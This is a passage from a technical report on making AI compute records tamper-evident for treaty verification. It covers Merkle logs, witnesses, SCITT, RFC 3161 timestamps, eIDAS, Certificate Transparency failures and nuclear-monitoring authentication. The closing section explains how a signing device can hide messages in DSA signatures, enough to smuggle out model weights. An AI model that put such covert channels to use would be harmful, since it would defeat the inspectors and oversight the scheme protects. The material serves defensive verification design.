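Suppose there are five witnesses and a root needs four signatures. To maintain two versions of the log, known as a split view, the operator needs eight signatures for each pair of conflicting roots. An honest witness signs only one version, while a corrupt witness may sign both, so at least three of the five must be corrupt to supply eight. In general, with *n* witnesses and a threshold of *t* signatures, a split view takes at least 2*t* − *n* corrupt witnesses. With a threshold of three out of five, one corrupt witness could be enough.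 But a high threshold makes obstruction easier. With a threshold of four, two witnesses who refused to sign could make an honest operator appear to have stopped reporting.

An inspectorate that receives every root directly from the site can protect itself without witnesses, because each new root must be consistent with those it already holds. If the agreement makes the inspectorate's list of roots authoritative, any other version of the log cannot serve as evidence. Several witnesses, some chosen by each side, should also keep copies of all the roots to protect the operator against an inspectorate that alters its list.

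### The SCITT architecture

In June 2026, the IETF published a general design for such logs called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust, or SCITT (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*). Applied to compute records, SCITT would work as follows.

1. The operator signs a statement. If the record is too large or too sensitive to share, the statement can contain only its hash.
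2. A transparency service, which keeps the log, checks the signature and applies its published rules for accepting statements.
3. The service adds the statement to the log.
4. It returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log.

The sample receipt in the document is for the last of eight entries and contains three hashes, which would be h7, h56 and h1234 in the tree above. Anyone can check a receipt without contacting the service, which would help if the service had closed by 2036. The checker would still need the service's public key and a reason to believe that nobody had stolen the private key.

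The service also has to record its acceptance rules in the log, so a court in 2036 could see which rules applied in 2026. Birkholz and colleagues advise against accepting any statement without a receipt from a trusted service. This would protect an operator against a record that someone fabricated in 2035 and backdated to 2026, unless the forger also had the service's key.

If someone steals a service's signing key, Birkholz and colleagues allow the service to roll its log back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. This is reasonable for software packages but fits a compliance archive badly, because a service that favoured one party could use a supposed theft as an excuse to remove records. Witnesses should therefore keep the roots from before any rollback. The operator can also register the same statement with several services and collect a receipt from each.

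SCITT is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. It covers only software supply chains, although its designers expect it to work for other kinds, including hardware. The related specifications are less mature. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which describes the interface for submitting statements, was still a draft in May 2026. In June, Fournet and Chamayou (2026) circulated a draft receipt format for one ledger system. Microsoft already documents a signing service that follows the same pattern of signed statements, an append-only log and receipts.

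### What the proofs assume and leave open

All these proofs assume that the operator can't find a collision, meaning two records with the same hash. Crosby and Wallach used the hash function SHA-1 in their prototype, and researchers have since produced collisions for it. Laurie and colleagues don't allow a log to change its hash function. If the function weakens, the log has to stop accepting entries and publish a final root. A new log then takes over, but the old records still depend on the old function.

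Someone also has to check the log. An operator that knows nobody will ever examine a particular root can tamper with the records under it, so Crosby and Wallach want every root to have some chance of an audit, with at least one auditor who can't be corrupted. Consistency proofs alone are not enough, because an operator could keep all the hashes and pass every check while altering or losing the records themselves. The inspectorate would discover this only when it challenged one of those records, perhaps ten years later, and it could not restore the original from the log.

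Crosby and Wallach also assume that whoever submits a record follows the rules when submitting it. In their setting, many separate clients send records to one untrusted logger. In a data centre, the operator may control both the chips and the log, so it can enter false records and still get valid proofs for them. Birkholz and colleagues likewise caution that an issuer may register some statements and withhold others, and that registration proves only who produced a statement.

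An agreed schedule for producing records can reveal some omissions. If every declared chip has to produce one numbered record a minute, chip 48,213 should have 43,200 records for June 2026, and a missing number would be easy to find. But the schedule wouldn't reveal chips that the operator never declared, because no records would be expected from them.

### How often roots should leave the site

The operator can change records and compute a new root until the inspectorate receives the root that covers them. If the interval between roots is Δ and a root takes time *d* to arrive, the operator has at most Δ + *d* to rewrite a record without leaving evidence. This maximum applies to a record made just after a root is computed. For records spread evenly over the interval, the average is Δ/2 + *d*. If the rules also allow the operator to hold a record for a time *M* before adding it to the log,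 the maximum rises to *M* + Δ + *d*. Laurie and colleagues reach a similar result for certificate logs, which have a fixed period in which to add an entry and may then show a root as old as that same period, so a bad certificate can go uninspected for up to twice the period.

The table shows what different intervals would mean for the running example, if roots arrived at once and the operator added records immediately.

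| Interval between roots | Records open to rewriting just before a root | Space for a year's root hashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100,000 | 16.8 megabytes |
| 1 hour | 6 million | 280 kilobytes |
| 1 day | 144 million | 12 kilobytes |
| 90 days | 13 billion | about 130 bytes |

With a 90-day interval, the operator could finish the 30-day run, wait to see whether anyone had noticed, and then write a false history for all 216 million records. An hourly interval would force it to start lying within an hour of the first record, before it knew whether the run would succeed or arouse suspicion. The operator would also have much less time to compute false weights that might survive a later test. Even one root a minute takes up very little space, so storage is not a reason to choose a long interval.

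Sending roots at short intervals doesn't help if the records were false from the start, or if the operator can stop sending roots whenever it likes. A three-day network failure, real or invented, would give the operator three days to rewrite records. Laurie and colleagues require a log to sign its root again with a new time even when it has no new entries. A compute agreement could adopt the same rule and treat any gap longer than the agreed interval as a reason for inspection.

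These limits all count from when the inspectorate received a root. If only the inspectorate recorded that time, the operator can dispute it in 2036.

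## How trusted timestamps fix a record in time

A third party can settle that dispute by confirming when the root existed. A trusted timestamp is a statement, signed by a third party called a timestamp authority, that a hash existed at a given time.

The date inside the chip's own record is much weaker evidence, because a valid signature does not show that the chip's clock was right. The operator controls the clocks at its own site, so in 2031 it could set one back to 3 June 2026, 14:07, and have chip 48,213 sign a new record. Someone who had copied the chip's key could sign a record with any date, without changing a clock.

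### The exchange with a timestamp authority

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), better known by its IETF number, RFC 3161, specifies a standard timestamping procedure. Suppose the operator wants a timestamp for the root it computed at 15:00 on 3 June 2026.

1. The operator sends the authority the root, the name of the hash function and a large random number. The authority never sees the records.
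2. The authority checks that it knows the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It should refuse the request if it considers the function weak.
3. The authority returns a token with the same hash and random number, the time, a unique serial number and, optionally, the accuracy of its clock. It signs the token with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
4. The operator checks the hash, the random number and the signature, and makes sure that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate.

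The random number guards against replay of an old token, as it does in an attestation report. But the operator chooses the number, so the inspectorate cannot use it to determine how old the records are.

If a timestamp token gives the time as 15:00:20 with an accuracy of one second, the authority created the token between 15:00:19 and 15:00:21. Nobody can tell which of two such tokens came first unless their times are more than two seconds apart or the authority guarantees the order.

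A checker in 2036 verifies the token's signature and the authority's certificate, then follows an inclusion proof from the root to the chip's record. The checker also confirms that the chip's certificate was valid and not yet revoked at the time given in the token. A record from 2026 would therefore still pass if someone stole the chip's key in 2031. For this check, the archive needs the lists of revoked certificates from 2026. It also needs the authority's certificate, which the authority leaves out of the token unless the operator asks for it.

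This works only if the timestamp covers the chip's signature as well as the text of the record. Otherwise a thief could sign an old text in 2031. A log that hashes each record together with its signature meets this condition.

A revocation date also shows only when someone reported a key stolen, which may be long after the theft. If a thief took a key in May 2026 and the owner noticed only in July, the thief could have signed records in June, before the revocation date. Adams and colleagues allow the parties to set a period for reporting a stolen key, and a signature may not be final until that period ends. A compute agreement would need such a deadline, because otherwise a guilty operator could wait until 2036 to report a theft.

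### Bracketing a record between two times

A timestamp proves only that a record existed before a certain time. An operator planning to hide the June run could in May write all 43,200 false "climate model" records for chip 48,213, then submit them on schedule and receive a genuine token every hour. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) therefore treats a timestamp in general only as evidence that nobody has backdated a document.

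Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, explain how to establish the earliest and latest times a document could have been created. To prove that the document was created after a given moment, its author includes information that nobody could have predicted before then. To prove that it was created before a given moment, its author uses the document to cause an event that others can observe, such as the issuing of a timestamp.

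The inspectorate can supply the unpredictable part by publishing a new random number every hour, which each chip must include in its records. A 256-bit number has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, so guessing it is hopeless. For one record of the running example, the sequence would be:

- 14:00:00: the inspectorate publishes a new number.
- 14:07:00: chip 48,213 writes a record containing the number and the weights hash 9c41, and signs it.
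- 15:00:00: the operator computes a root that covers the past hour's records.
- 15:00:20: the authority issues a token for the root, accurate to one second.

The record must therefore have been signed between 14:00:00 and 15:00:21. The exact minute still depends on the chip's clock, but the clock can't have been wrong by as much as an hour. One token an hour comes to 8,760 tokens a year, covering 52.6 billion records. With a new number and a new root every minute, and the authority still answering in twenty seconds, the window would shrink to less than a minute and a half.

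Whoever generates the number knows it in advance, so a corrupt inspector could sell it to the operator. The inspectorate and a neutral state could each supply half, so that one leak would not reveal the whole number. Public events can also supply the number. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, a late-1990s paper by Just, gives the closing prices of several stocks as an example of information that identifies a date.

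The number dates the record but not everything in it, so in June the operator could copy a weights hash from May into a new record. It would be safer for the chip to hash the number together with the weights in its memory, because the operator would then need the weights themselves after 14:00. The operator could still load old weights just to produce this hash. Haber and Stornetta point out that a timestamp can show that an event happened after one time and before another only if stamping is part of the event. Their example is a telephone switch that can't process a call without linking information from the previous call. Shavit's chips, which wait for the server's acknowledgement before they resume training, would come close to meeting this condition.

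A timestamp also does not expose a split view, because both versions of a log can receive genuine tokens. The operator could choose which version to present in 2036 unless the agreement counts only roots that the inspectorate or the witnesses received at the time. Haber and Stornetta expected routine stamping of business documents to work well because a company rarely knows in advance which documents will incriminate it, but an operator planning a forbidden run knows which records would.

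### A single authority

Neither the hash nor the signature prevents an authority from issuing a false timestamp. In 2035, a government that wanted to protect the operator could order a domestic authority to sign a token dated June 2026. The serial number would not necessarily reveal the fraud, because RFC 3161 requires serial numbers to be unique but not consecutive.

A thief who stole the authority's key could forge the same token. Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including the genuine ones. A guilty state could also exploit this by having its authority announce that the key was stolen if the tokens from 2026 incriminate the state. Adams and colleagues suggest getting a second token from another authority, or keeping an audit trail of every token issued, which may help to separate genuine tokens from backdated ones. An audit trail kept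 by the same authority would be of little use against its own government.

### Linked timestamps and published hashes

Haber and Stornetta wanted to make false timestamps difficult even for a dishonest service. Their service links each certificate to the one before:

C<sub>n</sub> = (n, t<sub>n</sub>, id<sub>n</sub>, y<sub>n</sub>; L<sub>n</sub>), where L<sub>n</sub> = (t<sub>n−1</sub>, id<sub>n−1</sub>, y<sub>n−1</sub>, H(L<sub>n−1</sub>))

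Here n is the number of the request, t its time, id the customer and y the hash that the customer submitted. L<sub>n</sub> repeats the details of the previous request and adds a hash of that request's own link. The service signs the certificate C<sub>n</sub> and later tells the customer who made the next request. Anyone who doubts the timestamp can ask that next customer for her certificate, which must contain y<sub>n</sub>, and continue along the chain in either direction. Haber and Stornetta argued that the service can't insert a record into the past because other customers already hold the certificates that followed. They thought the only possible fraud was a fake chain long enough to exhaust the person checking it.

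Suppose the timestamping service conspires with the operator in 2031 to backdate a false record. The service attaches the record to an entry from June 2026 as a second successor, then links new customers' requests to it. Someone who follows the chain forward from the false record meets only honest customers, but going backward leads to the customer behind the June 2026 entry, who may remember a different successor. The operator can prepare for this by having a harmless document stamped every so often in 2026. The service then attaches the false record to the entry just before one of these documents, because the customer behind that entry correctly remembers the operator as next in line.

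This would leave a gap of five years between the false record and the next entry, but Just notes that a checker might not know how to interpret the gap unless the rules set a maximum. The better remedy is to publish the hashes widely, so that everyone can see which chain is real. Just stresses that the original scheme is insecure without this publication.

Bayer and colleagues proposed combining all the hashes from a period in a Merkle tree and printing at least one root a day in a newspaper, which libraries would keep on microfilm. To backdate a record to June 2026, a forger would have to replace the printed root in every library that held it. The newspaper establishes only the day, so anyone who needs the hour must also keep the hourly roots.

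This method suits old records because a printed root, like a hash that both sides have held since 2026, depends on no secret key. It does depend on the hash function, and if that fails, every earlier timestamp becomes doubtful unless someone has renewed it in time. The method also depends on storage. The operator must keep the path from its record to the printed root, and Haber and Stornetta, in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, name the reliable availability of certain hashes as a condition of the method's security.

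### Anchoring in a public blockchain

A public blockchain such as Bitcoin's is a linked log that no single organisation runs and that thousands of computers hold copies of. Competing "miners" add a block of transactions about every ten minutes, and each block contains the hash of the one before. The operator anchors a log by putting its root into a transaction, or by paying a service to combine it with other customers' roots first. To backdate a root by five years, a forger would have to redo the computing work for five years of blocks and overtake everyone still adding new ones.

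No government can simply order such a network to issue a false date. A state that controlled most of the mining could keep the operator's transactions out or replace the last few blocks, but anyone with an older copy of the chain would notice a change that went back years. An anchored root's date is reliable only to within a few hours, because the miner sets the time of each block and Bitcoin's rules allow a time up to two hours ahead of the other computers' clocks.

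By 2036 the miners might also have abandoned the chain. Repeating the work would then be much easier, and genuine copies of the chain might be scarce. The parties can protect themselves by keeping the block headers, the short summaries that link the blocks. Each header is 80 bytes, so ten years of them take up about 42 megabytes.

### Several authorities in rival jurisdictions

For a dispute between states, the most practical protection is to use several authorities that answer to different governments. The operator could send every root to one authority in its own country, one in the rival state and one in a neutral state. If the agreement requires tokens from both rivals, the operator can't backdate a record without its opponent's help, and the accuser can't fabricate a record from 2026 without help from the operator's side. As with witnesses, requiring both also lets either rival obstruct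 by refusing to issue tokens. Accepting any two of the three tokens prevents this, but a forger then needs help from only one rival's authority and the neutral one.

Haber and Stornetta proposed a different way to spread trust, in which the document's hash selects *k* witnesses at random from a large population. If half the population were corrupt, a forger would need about 2<sup>*k*</sup> attempts to find a hash that selected only corrupt witnesses, or about a trillion with 40 witnesses. This would be a poor defence here, because an operator can change the random number in its record and try again, and a large data centre can easily compute a trillion hashes. A few states making an agreement would also struggle to find enough independent witnesses.

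Rival states could run separate timestamp systems and combine their results. Bayer and colleagues imagined the western and eastern hemispheres each producing a root every hour under their own rules, which anyone could then combine into a single global root. Once both sides have published the global root, neither can rewrite its own half without contradicting the other's copy.

### Legal effect under eIDAS

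In the European Union, Article 41 of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, forbids courts to reject a timestamp solely because it is electronic or not "qualified". Courts must also presume that a qualified timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the data are unchanged, so anyone who disputes the date has to produce evidence against it. This presumption doesn't cover whether the record is true or the archive is complete.

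A qualified timestamp must bind the time to the data so that nobody can change the data unnoticed, use an accurate time source linked to Coordinated Universal Time, and carry the provider's signature or an equivalent. An accredited assessor audits the provider at least every two years. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) adds technical standards. Providers that follow them use RFC 3161 over an encrypted connection, keep their signing keys in certified hardware, and have a penetration test every year.

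eIDAS gives a similar presumption to qualified electronic ledgers, which qualified providers must create and manage. A public blockchain run by anonymous miners doesn't meet that requirement. A court may still consider a root anchored there as evidence, without presuming that its date is right.

The regulation has severe limits in a dispute between states. It binds courts in the EU but not a foreign government or an international tribunal. It applies to providers established in the EU, and gives services from elsewhere equal status only if the EU has recognised them through an implementing act or an agreement. Each member state also designates the body that grants qualified status, so if an EU member were the accused party, a body it designated might have approved the timestamping authority. Britain's departure from the EU shows how legal rules can diverge within the lifetime of an archive.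 The British version of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* keeps the presumption in Article 41, *Legal effect of electronic time stamps*, but has omitted the article on international recognition since 31 December 2020.

eIDAS also excludes services used only within a closed system that a defined set of participants has agreed on. A timestamp service built solely for the parties to a compute agreement would probably fall under this exclusion and gain no presumption even in an EU court. The parties would have to write a presumption into the agreement itself, naming the authorities whose tokens count, how many tokens a root needs, and what evidence is enough to overturn a date.

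## What running logs and timestamp services have shown

Certificate Transparency, the public logging of website certificates, is the longest-running large-scale trial of append-only logs. A website certificate is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given site. Browsers rely on it to avoid connecting to an impostor. A careless or dishonest authority can issue a certificate to someone who doesn't control the site, and the site's owner used to have little chance of noticing. Authorities now send certificates to public logs, which anyone can download and search.

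### Scale and rules

The logs take in almost as many entries as the data centre in the running example would produce. TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) cites a count by the internet company Cloudflare of 10.94 billion certificates logged in the first quarter of 2026, or about 122 million a day. The data centre's 100,000 chips would produce 144 million records a day. But eight organisations, listed in Acer's *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (2025), run these logs, while the data centre might put all its records in one log of its own.

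Google sets many of the rules, because its browser Chrome rejects certificates that break them. Its *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires a certificate to carry signed receipts from two different logs, or three if it is valid for more than 180 days. At least two organisations must run those logs, and at least one log must still be in good standing when the browser checks. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires each new log to accept only certificates that expire within a set range of dates, which limits the size of each log and the damage if one fails. On 1 June 2026, DigiCert, a large certificate authority that also runs logs, stopped letting customers opt out of logging, because Google now requires authorities to log every certificate.

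A receipt is the log operator's signed promise to add a certificate to the log within a fixed time, usually 24 hours for older logs, so it does not prove that the certificate is already there. Let's Encrypt (2025), another authority that runs logs, reports that operators of important logs have broken this promise several times. Google therefore allows a newer type of log at most one minute (DeBlasio, 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*). By November 2025, three log operators had logs of this type that Chrome accepted (DeBlasio, 2025, *Discussion*). A short limit on how long an AI operator may hold back a record would therefore not be an unusual demand.

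Reading the logs can be harder than writing to them. In April 2026, in a thread started by Valsorda's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026), John Schanck wrote that Mozilla's software for tracking revoked certificates was picking up certificates slowly, if at all, from logs run by DigiCert, Google and TrustAsia. An inspectorate that wants to check a whole log has to read entries as fast as the operator adds them.

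### The flipped bit in Yeti 2022

*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Andrew Ayer, agwa.name, 2021) describes the failure of Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert. Ayer runs Cert Spotter, a monitor that downloads every entry in a log, computes the root and compares it with the root that the log operator signed. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter raised an alert because the root it had computed from the first 65,569,149 entries differed from DigiCert's. Google had also noticed problems. Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, a certificate whose hash was missing from the tree.

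DigiCert then reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before it signed the root. To test this, Ayer computed the correct hash, flipped each of its 256 bits in turn, and looked for each result in the tree. He found a match when he flipped the last bit of the first byte. The correct hash begins with b7 in hexadecimal, and the one in the log begins with b6.

Nobody could repair the log. DigiCert would have needed a certificate that hashed to the wrong value, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. It also could not correct the tree, because it had already signed a root for that number of entries, and a second root would have been indistinguishable from a split view. In a message to the log policy mailing list, Andrew Ayer contrasted this with an earlier fault in the Nimbus 2018 log, whose operator had been able to correct the entries it served to match the signed roots. Chrome retired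 Yeti 2022 on 21 July, as announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021). Older receipts from the log still counted if the certificate also had one from a log that Chrome had not retired.

The public data established part of what had happened. Substituting another certificate would have changed about half the bits of the hash, so a one-bit difference practically rules out a substitution. The signed root includes the wrong hash, so the bit must have flipped before DigiCert signed. DigiCert's account suggested the right test, and outsiders could run it themselves, but they could not determine what had flipped the bit. Ayer and O'Brien both suggested a hardware fault or a cosmic ray, and O'Brien wrote that he had no evidence of any fault by DigiCert. The data would look the same if a log operator had deliberately flipped a bit to get rid of an embarrassing log.

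A compute agreement should therefore not let one damaged entry discredit a whole archive. An inclusion proof for any other entry still leads to the signed root, because that root was computed with the wrong hash included. Only checks that depend on the damaged entry fail. Chrome could retire the whole log because each certificate had receipts from other logs, but an AI operator's log may hold the only evidence of what the operator's chips did.

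Such failures are common enough to plan for. Ayer counted seven log failures before this one. DeBlasio (2022), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, reported that DigiCert had lost more logs to database failures. Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, announced the retirement of another log after errors that DigiCert could not correct.

### The exposed key of DigiCert's Log Server 2

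A year before the Yeti failure, an intruder broke into the servers of an older DigiCert log through a flaw in Salt, the program DigiCert used to send commands to those servers from a central machine. The flaw let anyone who could reach the central machine use it without logging in. Writing for DigiCert in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, Rowley (2020) explained that this machine was open to the public internet because the hosting company had offered no private network when DigiCert set up the log.

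Rowley announced on 3 May 2020 that the intruder had compromised the log's signing key at 7 p.m. the previous day. Later on 3 May, he was less certain. The intruder could have requested the key, but had made his presence obvious by running other services on the machines and did not seem to know what he had gained access to. DigiCert doubted that he had taken the key but could not rule it out, and said publicly on 4 May that the key "may have been exposed" (DigiCert, 2020).

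Readers could not have detected the theft of a key from the log itself, because receipts signed with a stolen key look genuine. They could still trust older entries if they had a root from before the break-in. Rowley identified the last good root as one dated 17:00:02 on 2 May, two hours before the intrusion, but by his account DigiCert did not publish it until five the next morning. Outsiders therefore had to take DigiCert's word for both the signing time and the time of the intrusion. If DigiCert had sent the root to outside witnesses as soon as it signed it, they could have confirmed the signing time.

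In *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, O'Brien (2020) wrote that Chrome treats nearly every incident as intentional because it can't distinguish accidental from intentional misbehaviour. But Chrome accepted receipts dated up to when DigiCert closed the log to new entries, about 22 hours after the intrusion. When a reader asked why, O'Brien replied that the cut-off date was unrelated to when anyone might have misused the key. An earlier date would have broken certificates whose owners had followed the rules, and every affected certificate had a receipt from at least one other approved log. A tribunal in 2036 could not use this reasoning to decide whether one particular record was genuine.

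### Checks for split views and the witnesses of 2026

Laurie and colleagues left the design of gossip to others. According to Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023), the IETF drafted a complicated proposal and abandoned it, and no browser seems to have adopted the idea. Browsers check that a certificate carries receipts, but they don't compare roots.

Monitors do most of the checking instead. Acer describes a Google system that tests in near real time whether logs are available, include the certificates sent to them and keep their trees consistent. Cert Spotter also checks the receipts in the certificates it downloads. In a post on agwa.name (2023), Ayer wrote that Cert Spotter had never found a receipt for a certificate that the log had failed to publish. However, Cert Spotter gets its certificates from the logs, so it would miss any certificate that appeared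 in none of them.

Chrome covers some of this gap by sampling certificates that people encounter. Chrome engineer Chris Thompson explained in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl, 2024) that the browser selects one connection in 10,000 and checks whether Google knows of the certificate's receipt. These checks had already exposed receipts for certificates missing from a log called Sabre 2025h1. They could also expose a split view if the certificate appeared only in the version of the log that Google had not seen.

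Chrome samples far too few connections to catch a careful attacker. If someone used an unlogged certificate for 100 connections, Chrome would have about a 1% chance of selecting at least one of them. The chance would reach 90% after about 23,000 connections, or more if the same browsers kept returning, because Chrome avoids repeating checks. Thompson's colleague Joe DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that the method works for finding unintended faults but is not effective against a targeted attack. The operator in a compute dispute would be much more like the targeted attacker.

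Witnesses address split views more directly. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices that custodians in different places run for TrustFabric, a team at Google. An earlier version of the network covered logs of software packages, Android builds and firmware. Transparency.dev points out that the whole network relies on TrustFabric's reputation and calls for more independent organisations to join. If a compute agreement required, say, 12 signatures out of 15, a single flaw in software shared by all the devices could defeat the threshold.

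Several public witnesses that other logs can use were still test services in the first half of 2026. Google was running development and staging witnesses and still preparing one for production. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users to expect bugs and says that no one will be paged if it goes down. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes a testing witness offered until December 2029. Its keys change every year, so anyone checking its signatures in 2036 would need the old key that made them. All three organisations also run certificate logs. States making a compute agreement could reuse the software, but they would have to appoint and pay for witnesses that stay in service for as long as the agreement lasts.

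### Wrong dates and Estonia's registers

Even an honestly run log can give the wrong time. Gable (2022) reported in *Oak 2022* that a Let's Encrypt log was serving a few entries with dates several days or weeks too late. A database migration in December 2021 caused the fault, which went undetected until the following year. The errors stood out because neighbouring entries normally have dates within a few seconds of each other. A single timestamp token has no neighbours to compare it with, which is another reason to keep timestamps in a log.

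Estonia has used linked, hash-based timestamps for state records since about 2012. These records include the health, property, business and inheritance registers. Guardtime, an Estonian company, developed the service and calls it keyless. Each second, the service combines the hashes that customers submit into one tree and adds the root to a growing chain. From time to time, Guardtime prints in newspapers a value that fixes the whole chain, much as Bayer and colleagues proposed. Until the next value is printed, the date on a new timestamp still depends on an ordinary signature.

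The Estonian system shows that a state can timestamp register entries routinely for more than a decade. Publicity from Guardtime and the government is the main basis for other claims, notably that the service can handle almost unlimited volume and that even insiders can't change a record unnoticed. Years without a reported alteration could mean that nobody tampered with the registers, or that nobody compared the altered entries with their proofs. Estonia uses the system mainly to protect its records from intruders and disloyal staff, whereas in a compute dispute the state itself might want to falsify the record. A foreign inspectorate would therefore need its own copies of the printed values.

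### Events lost before a log can protect them

A log protects an event only once the machine has recorded and hashed it. Busy servers produce audit events, such as a program opening a file, in bursts that can exceed what the logging software can handle. If the software drops events before hashing them, the log's proofs remain valid and don't reveal the loss unless each event already had a number. An intruder who takes control of a server may also be able to delete events still waiting to be hashed.

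*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Hoang and Shoaib, 2025) found that existing tamper-evident systems slow machines down and lose much of their data under heavy load. The researchers built Nitro, which uses a Linux feature for running small programs inside the operating system without rebuilding it. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than earlier systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better under realistic workloads, with almost no lost data. A second version, Nitro-R, reduces the load further by discarding some log data inside the operating system before processing it. An agreement that allowed this would have to define what the software may discard, because inspectors could not examine discarded events later.

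A data centre can't use these ratios to work out how much of its own computing time the logging would take. One record per chip per minute is a light load, and none of the example's chips would need anything like Nitro. The load would be much heavier if inspectors wanted a record of every program start and file access on the servers that control the chips. In that case, operators should measure how many events go unrecorded at peak load before an agreement makes a missing event a violation.

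### From public certificates to secret records

Ayer could find the fault in Yeti 2022 because certificates are public, so he could recompute the hashes of all 65 million entries. An AI operator would submit only hashes of its secret records, so outsiders could not make the same check. If one of those hashes had a flipped bit, every inclusion and consistency proof would still work. With 800 random challenges among a year's 52.6 billion records, the chance of finding one faulty record is about one in 66 million. If a challenge did hit that record in 2036, an honest operator would appear to have changed it.

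The operator can reduce this risk by doing what Ayer did, on its own premises. Each night it could recompute the day's hashes from the stored records, compare them with the log, and report any mismatch while the cause is still easy to investigate. For a single flipped bit, Ayer's test needs at most 256 attempts and reveals nothing about the record. The inspectorate would still have to rely on the operator to run the check honestly, or on a device inside the data centre that both sides trust.

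Certificate Transparency also relies on people who have their own reasons to check the logs. A bank, for example, wants to know if someone has obtained a certificate in its name. Only the inspectorate and perhaps a rival state have a comparable interest in the records of a particular chip. Google can also retire a faulty log within weeks because other logs take over, whereas an inspectorate can't replace the only log of a foreign data centre.

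Certificate logs have had little need to last. Each new log covers a limited range of expiry dates, and its operator can close it once those certificates have expired. Valsorda (2026), in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, reported that one such log closed in January 2026 with 100% uptime by Google's measurements, and that its contents remained available as a public download. Anyone who wants those entries in 2036 can save a copy now, but outsiders could not do this with secret compute records.

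## How nuclear inspectorates authenticate monitoring data

Nuclear inspectorates have decades of experience with records that outsiders can't check, because they place instruments on the territory of states that may want to deceive them. Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), he calls the inspected state the host and the inspecting side the monitor. In a compute agreement, the host would be the operator and the monitor would be the inspectorate.

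### Three parties and one instrument

A seismometer that a monitor has installed in a host country to detect underground nuclear tests sends its data unencrypted, with a tag that shows they are genuine. The data are unencrypted because the host wants to read everything the instrument sends, in case it also sends military secrets. The tag is needed because the monitor wants to be sure that the host hasn't altered a recording, invented one or resent an old one. If the monitor accuses the host of a test, other states also want to know that the monitor didn't make up the evidence.

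One way to compute the tag is with a secret key that the instrument and the monitor share. Mukhortova, in a conference poster on data from test ban inspections, gives the formula for a common version called HMAC:

HMAC = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

M is the message, K the key and H a hash function. The two pads are fixed values that the formula combines with the key bit by bit. Nobody without K can compute the tag, so a host that lacks K can't change the data unnoticed. But the monitor needs K to check the tag, so it could change a recorded magnitude from 2.1 to 4.8 and compute a new tag. Other states could not detect this, and a guilty host could dismiss a genuine recording as the monitor's forgery. If the host had K as well, either side could forge data. In *Spent Fuel NDA Project*, a Sandia study of instruments for measuring spent nuclear fuel, Baldwin (2014) considers secret keys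 appropriate only when a single party needs authenticated data.

Public-key signatures work well when several parties need to check the data, because the key used to check a signature can't create one. Baldwin thinks the instrument should ideally generate both the private and public keys internally. But if the monitor built the instrument, the host can't easily confirm that no copy of the private key is kept elsewhere. Simmons's solution links two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed.

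| Method | Who could make a false record that passes | Who can rely on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key shared by instrument and monitor | The monitor | The monitor |
| Signing key in an instrument the monitor built | The monitor, if it kept a copy of the key | The monitor and anyone who trusts it |
| A channel contributed by each party | Only all the parties together | Every party |

Simmons also claims that no party acting alone can reduce the others' confidence in the data. This would help in the 2036 dispute. If the operator, the inspectorate and a neutral state had each supplied a signing device, the operator could publish its own key in 2031 and claim that anyone might have forged the records, but a tribunal could still rely on the neutral state's signatures.

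He assumes that the instrument works as intended and considers only what someone might do to the data afterwards. Baldwin points out that data can also be faked before it is signed. If a sealed, trusted box signs the readings but the cable from the detector is unprotected, someone can attach a pulse generator to the cable and the box will sign the false readings.

### A message hidden in the signature

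Simmons discovered that a signature can carry a secret message. The host can read the seismometer's data, but the signature looks like a string of random digits. In many schemes the signer picks a new random number for each signature, so the same recording has an enormous number of valid signatures. An instrument that has been tampered with can encode a message by selecting which of them to use.

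For example, to send ten secret bits, enough to identify one of 1,000 missile silos, the instrument can keep making signatures until one ends in those bits, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. The host sees harmless data with a valid signature.

A receiver who knows the instrument's private key can obtain far more. In the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), which the US government adopted as a standard in the 1990s, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s:

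s = k<sup>−1</sup>(H(M) + xr) mod q

Here x is the private key, k is the random number and q is a fixed public number. Someone who knows x can rearrange the equation and recover k:

k = s<sup>−1</sup>(H(M) + xr) mod q

The instrument can therefore use an encrypted message in place of the random number. With a 256-bit q, each signature can carry up to about 32 bytes of the message. If the inspectorate supplied a device that signed every record in the running example, the device could smuggle out 4.6 gigabytes a day. A terabyte of model weights would take about seven months, if the device could read the weights. If it signed only one root an hour, it could send no more than 768 bytes a day.

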